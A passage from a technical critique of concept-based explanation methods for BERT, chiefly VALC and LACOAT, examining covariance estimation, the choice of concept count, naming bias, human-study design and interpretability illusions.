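This is 0.02 if the prior has as much weight as ten words, 0.1 if it has as much as 54, and 0.5 only if it has as much as 490. A weak prior therefore makes the concept far too narrow in hundreds of directions, and a strong one largely determines the matrix. Wang and colleagues do not list the prior's values among their experimental settings, so readers cannot tell which happened.

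The choice affects which concept a new word is assigned to. If the estimate is 0.1 and the true variance is 1, the missing directions lower the word's log density by about 1,400 on average, compared with 140 under the correct variance. Two concepts will usually be missing different directions, and by a rough calculation their penalties for the same word could easily differ by 100. In the earlier example, where two centres were 0.2 apart in every dimension, that distance contributed only about 15. The assignment could then depend more on gaps in the training data than on the word's meaning.

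This is harder in late layers, where embeddings are spread very unevenly across directions, as Ethayarajh showed in a 2019 paper that Yu and colleagues cite. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and two concepts differ by 3 in the second. That difference is three standard deviations, but it hardly affects ordinary distance, which the first direction dominates. An accurate full covariance matrix corrects for this imbalance, but a prior centred on equal variance in every direction pulls the estimate back towards ordinary distance.

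An analyst could use fewer parameters. If all concepts shared one covariance matrix, the analyst could estimate it from all 49,000 words. A diagonal matrix needs only 768 numbers but ignores correlations between dimensions. The factor analysers that Shafran and colleagues used are a compromise. With ten directions in 768 dimensions, each would need about 8,400 numbers for its covariance.

### How many concepts

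The number of concepts, $K$, determines how many words each one gets. Wang and colleagues set it to 100 for every dataset to match earlier topic models, and say that this balances detail against overfitting. But 20 Newsgroups has almost 16 times as many words as M10, so the same $K$ is unlikely to strike the same balance in both.

The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule, applies a penalty of half the logarithm of the sample size for every extra parameter. On M10, one more concept with a full covariance matrix adds about 1.6 million to the penalty. To offset this, the concept would have to raise the log density of its own 490 words by about 3,300 each. The exact figure is unreliable here because the rule assumes far more data than parameters, but it gives a sense of how large the penalty for 100 such concepts is.

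With ten concepts, each would have about 4,900 words, or more than six per dimension. But M10 also has ten subject classes, and concepts that only reproduced those classes would explain nothing. With several hundred concepts, a theme may split into concepts that differ only in grammar or a few words. No value of $K$ is right for every purpose, but a concept that persists as $K$ changes from 80 to 120 deserves more confidence than one that appears only at 100. LACOAT's tree of clusters makes this easy to check.

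### From a list of words to a name

To name a concept, Wang and colleagues average all the contextual embeddings of each word in the dataset and list the words whose averages are closest to the concept's centre. Averaging discards the context of each use. In the earlier one-dimensional example, verb uses of "trump" centred on 0 and surname uses on 2. If both are equally common, the average is 1, and "trump" may appear on neither concept's list even though half of its uses belong to each.

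A person then chooses a name that fits the list. The last column of this table gives other names that fit about as well.

| Dataset | Some of the nearest words | Published name | Another possible name |
|---|---|---|---|
| M10 | term, summer, heating | Farming | Seasons |
| RTE | secretly, infected, hidden, illegally, sniper | Conspiracy | Threats |
| RTE | Bolivian, Fiji, Surrey, Dutch, Caribbean | Citizenship | Places and peoples |
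| MRPC | suspect, police, house | Policing | Crime reports |

RTE is a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and MRPC is the paraphrase dataset. The last row describes Concept 20 on MRPC. An appendix calls it "policing", but the introduction calls it "government" and uses it to explain the words "chided" and "tax" in a sentence about politics. "Policing" would be a strange explanation for "tax", although either name could be defended, since police forces are part of government and "house" might mean the House of Representatives. The explanation a reader gets for the same prediction therefore depends on which name they see.

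The prediction can also influence how a concept is named. "Farming" seems an odd name for "term", "summer" and "heating", but it fits well with the agriculture label that Wang and colleagues used the concept to explain. They do not say whether the person who named the concept had seen BERT's labels. Showing the namer only the words would prevent this influence.

The published examples are also selected. Wang and colleagues discard the concepts that rank highly for the largest number of different words, then show a few of the rest. This is a sensible way to find specific concepts, but it does not establish how many of the 100 have a clear theme. Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, reported what share of a sample of BERT's clusters made sense to annotators.

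Plots of the concepts can also mislead. Wang and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces the 768 dimensions to the two in which the plotted words vary most. On the M10 plot, economics and social contact lie close together while farming is further away, which they take as evidence that VALC captures similarity between concepts. According to their appendix, however, some plots, including the M10 plot, have an additional linear transformation that scatters the words more clearly. Such a transformation can change which points are neighbours. For example, (1, 0) is nearer to the origin than (0, 2), but a threefold horizontal stretch moves it to (3, 0), which is further away. Distances between the original centres would be better evidence.

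### LACOAT's human study

LACOAT leaves the description to a language model, ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues asked four annotators to judge both the clusters and the generated descriptions for 50 predictions. They took the majority or average answer for each, with these results:

| Question | All 50 | 28 correct predictions | 22 wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept related to the text? (yes / no) | 48 / 2 | 28 / 0 | 20 / 2 |
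| Does the concept help you understand the prediction? (helps / neutral / hinders) | 44 / 6 / 0 | 27 / 1 / 0 | 17 / 5 / 0 |
| Does the generated text help? (helps / neutral / hinders) | 17 / 29 / 4 | 16 / 10 / 2 | 1 / 19 / 2 |
| Does the text describe the concept accurately? (yes / no) | 22 / 28 | 17 / 11 | 5 / 17 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? (yes / no) | 23 / 27 | 17 / 11 | 6 / 16 |

The clusters did much better than the descriptions. Annotators found the description inaccurate in 28 of the 50 cases, so a user who read only the generated text would often misunderstand the concept. For wrong predictions, the text helped in one of 22 cases. Yu and colleagues explain that ChatGPT often described the text and the cluster as unrelated. They suggest that such a reply could warn users of a possible error, and that a better prompt might make the warning clearer.

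The sample must have been deliberately chosen to include errors, because 44% of its predictions were wrong, whereas the fine-tuned models are wrong about 3% to 6% of the time on the sentiment and part-of-speech tests. Most predictions are correct in ordinary use, so the generated text would probably help a little over half the time instead of 34%.

The favourable results for the clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because the study had no control in which annotators saw clusters chosen at random or by a search for similar training sentences. Such a search would also find text related to the input. The second question measures plausibility, since it is about whether people feel that they understand the prediction. The numbers of samples and annotators are also unclear, as the main text reports 50 samples and four annotators, while the appendix mentions 100 samples and has three annotators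 answering the questions.

In a second comparison, four annotators scored explanations from LACOAT, integrated gradients and COCKATIEL for usefulness, from 1 to 3, on 100 texts. Individual annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as both others in 72% to 87% of cases, and the figure was 89% when their ratings were averaged. These figures count ties in LACOAT's favour. An annotator who scored all three methods at random would get 52%, and one who always gave equal scores would get 100%. LACOAT's explanations also covered three layers, while the other methods showed one each. Yu and colleagues argue that these were the best settings for each method, but the extra layers may account for some of the preference.

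They withheld the predicted label from ChatGPT because, when they supplied it, ChatGPT described a relationship between the text, the cluster and the label whether the label was right or wrong. A fluent justification is therefore not evidence that the model being explained had a good reason for its prediction, or that ChatGPT has found the real one.

### When a clear theme is an illusion

People also find themes easily. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and directions in BERT. Within one dataset, the top sentences often had an obvious theme, but in another dataset the same neuron could have a different, equally obvious theme. Each dataset covers a small part of the language, and the top sentences are a small part of the dataset, so the theme may come from the texts rather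 than the neuron. Anyone naming a VALC concept should therefore check the name on a second corpus, and on words far from the concept's centre as well as close to it.

Topic modellers have had similar trouble measuring whether a list of words makes sense. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues inserted an unrelated word into a topic's list and asked people to find it. Models that assigned higher probability to unseen documents sometimes had topics in which the intruder was harder to spot. A model with a better likelihood or ELBO may therefore have less readable concepts. Automated coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's words occur together, can't safely replace human judgement. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues found that one model could score better than another when human judgements showed no such difference.

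The scores used to check automated names for SAE concepts also may not show whether the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. They had a language model describe each concept from examples that activated it, then scored each description by how well it predicted the concept's activations. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

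A random transformer still receives different vectors for different words, so a concept that is active only on "summer" is easy to describe and scores well, although the network has learned nothing about summer. The description may be accurate about the text without showing what the model learned in training. A naming score is more informative when it is higher than the score for an untrained copy of the same network, and the same control would suit VALC and LACOAT.

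### Imperfect concepts as hypotheses

Peng and colleagues accept that individual SAE concepts can be unreliable, but argue that this does less harm when the aim is to find something to investigate. In one method they describe, a researcher studying why some news headlines attract more readers trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the concepts that predict engagement, and has a language model name them. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". People or a language model can then label which headlines mention protests, and the researcher can test the hypothesis with these labels instead of the SAE's activations. The test should reveal whether the concept was badly estimated or badly named.

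In the study that Peng and colleagues cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word-sequence counts or direct prompting of a language model, and raters found them more helpful. In another case, researchers found that concepts for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active when a language model had finished only the first line of a couplet. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme in advance, which interventions confirmed.

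Disagreement between seeds can be useful for generating hypotheses, since several runs may produce more of them than one. The later test must be strict and use texts that played no part in choosing the concepts, because if a researcher tries 100 useless concepts at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to work. The method also can't show that a list of hypotheses is complete, because the true cause may be a concept that no run isolated.

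VALC's Concept 20 could be treated this way. Its two names are rival hypotheses, and annotators could mark which MRPC sentences concern policing and which concern government, then compare their marks with VALC's assignments. A further test would have to show whether the better-fitting theme affects BERT's answers. But someone who receives a single explanation for a decision about a loan or a medical claim usually has no access to the model and no set of texts on which to test the explanation, so the concept and its name must already be right.
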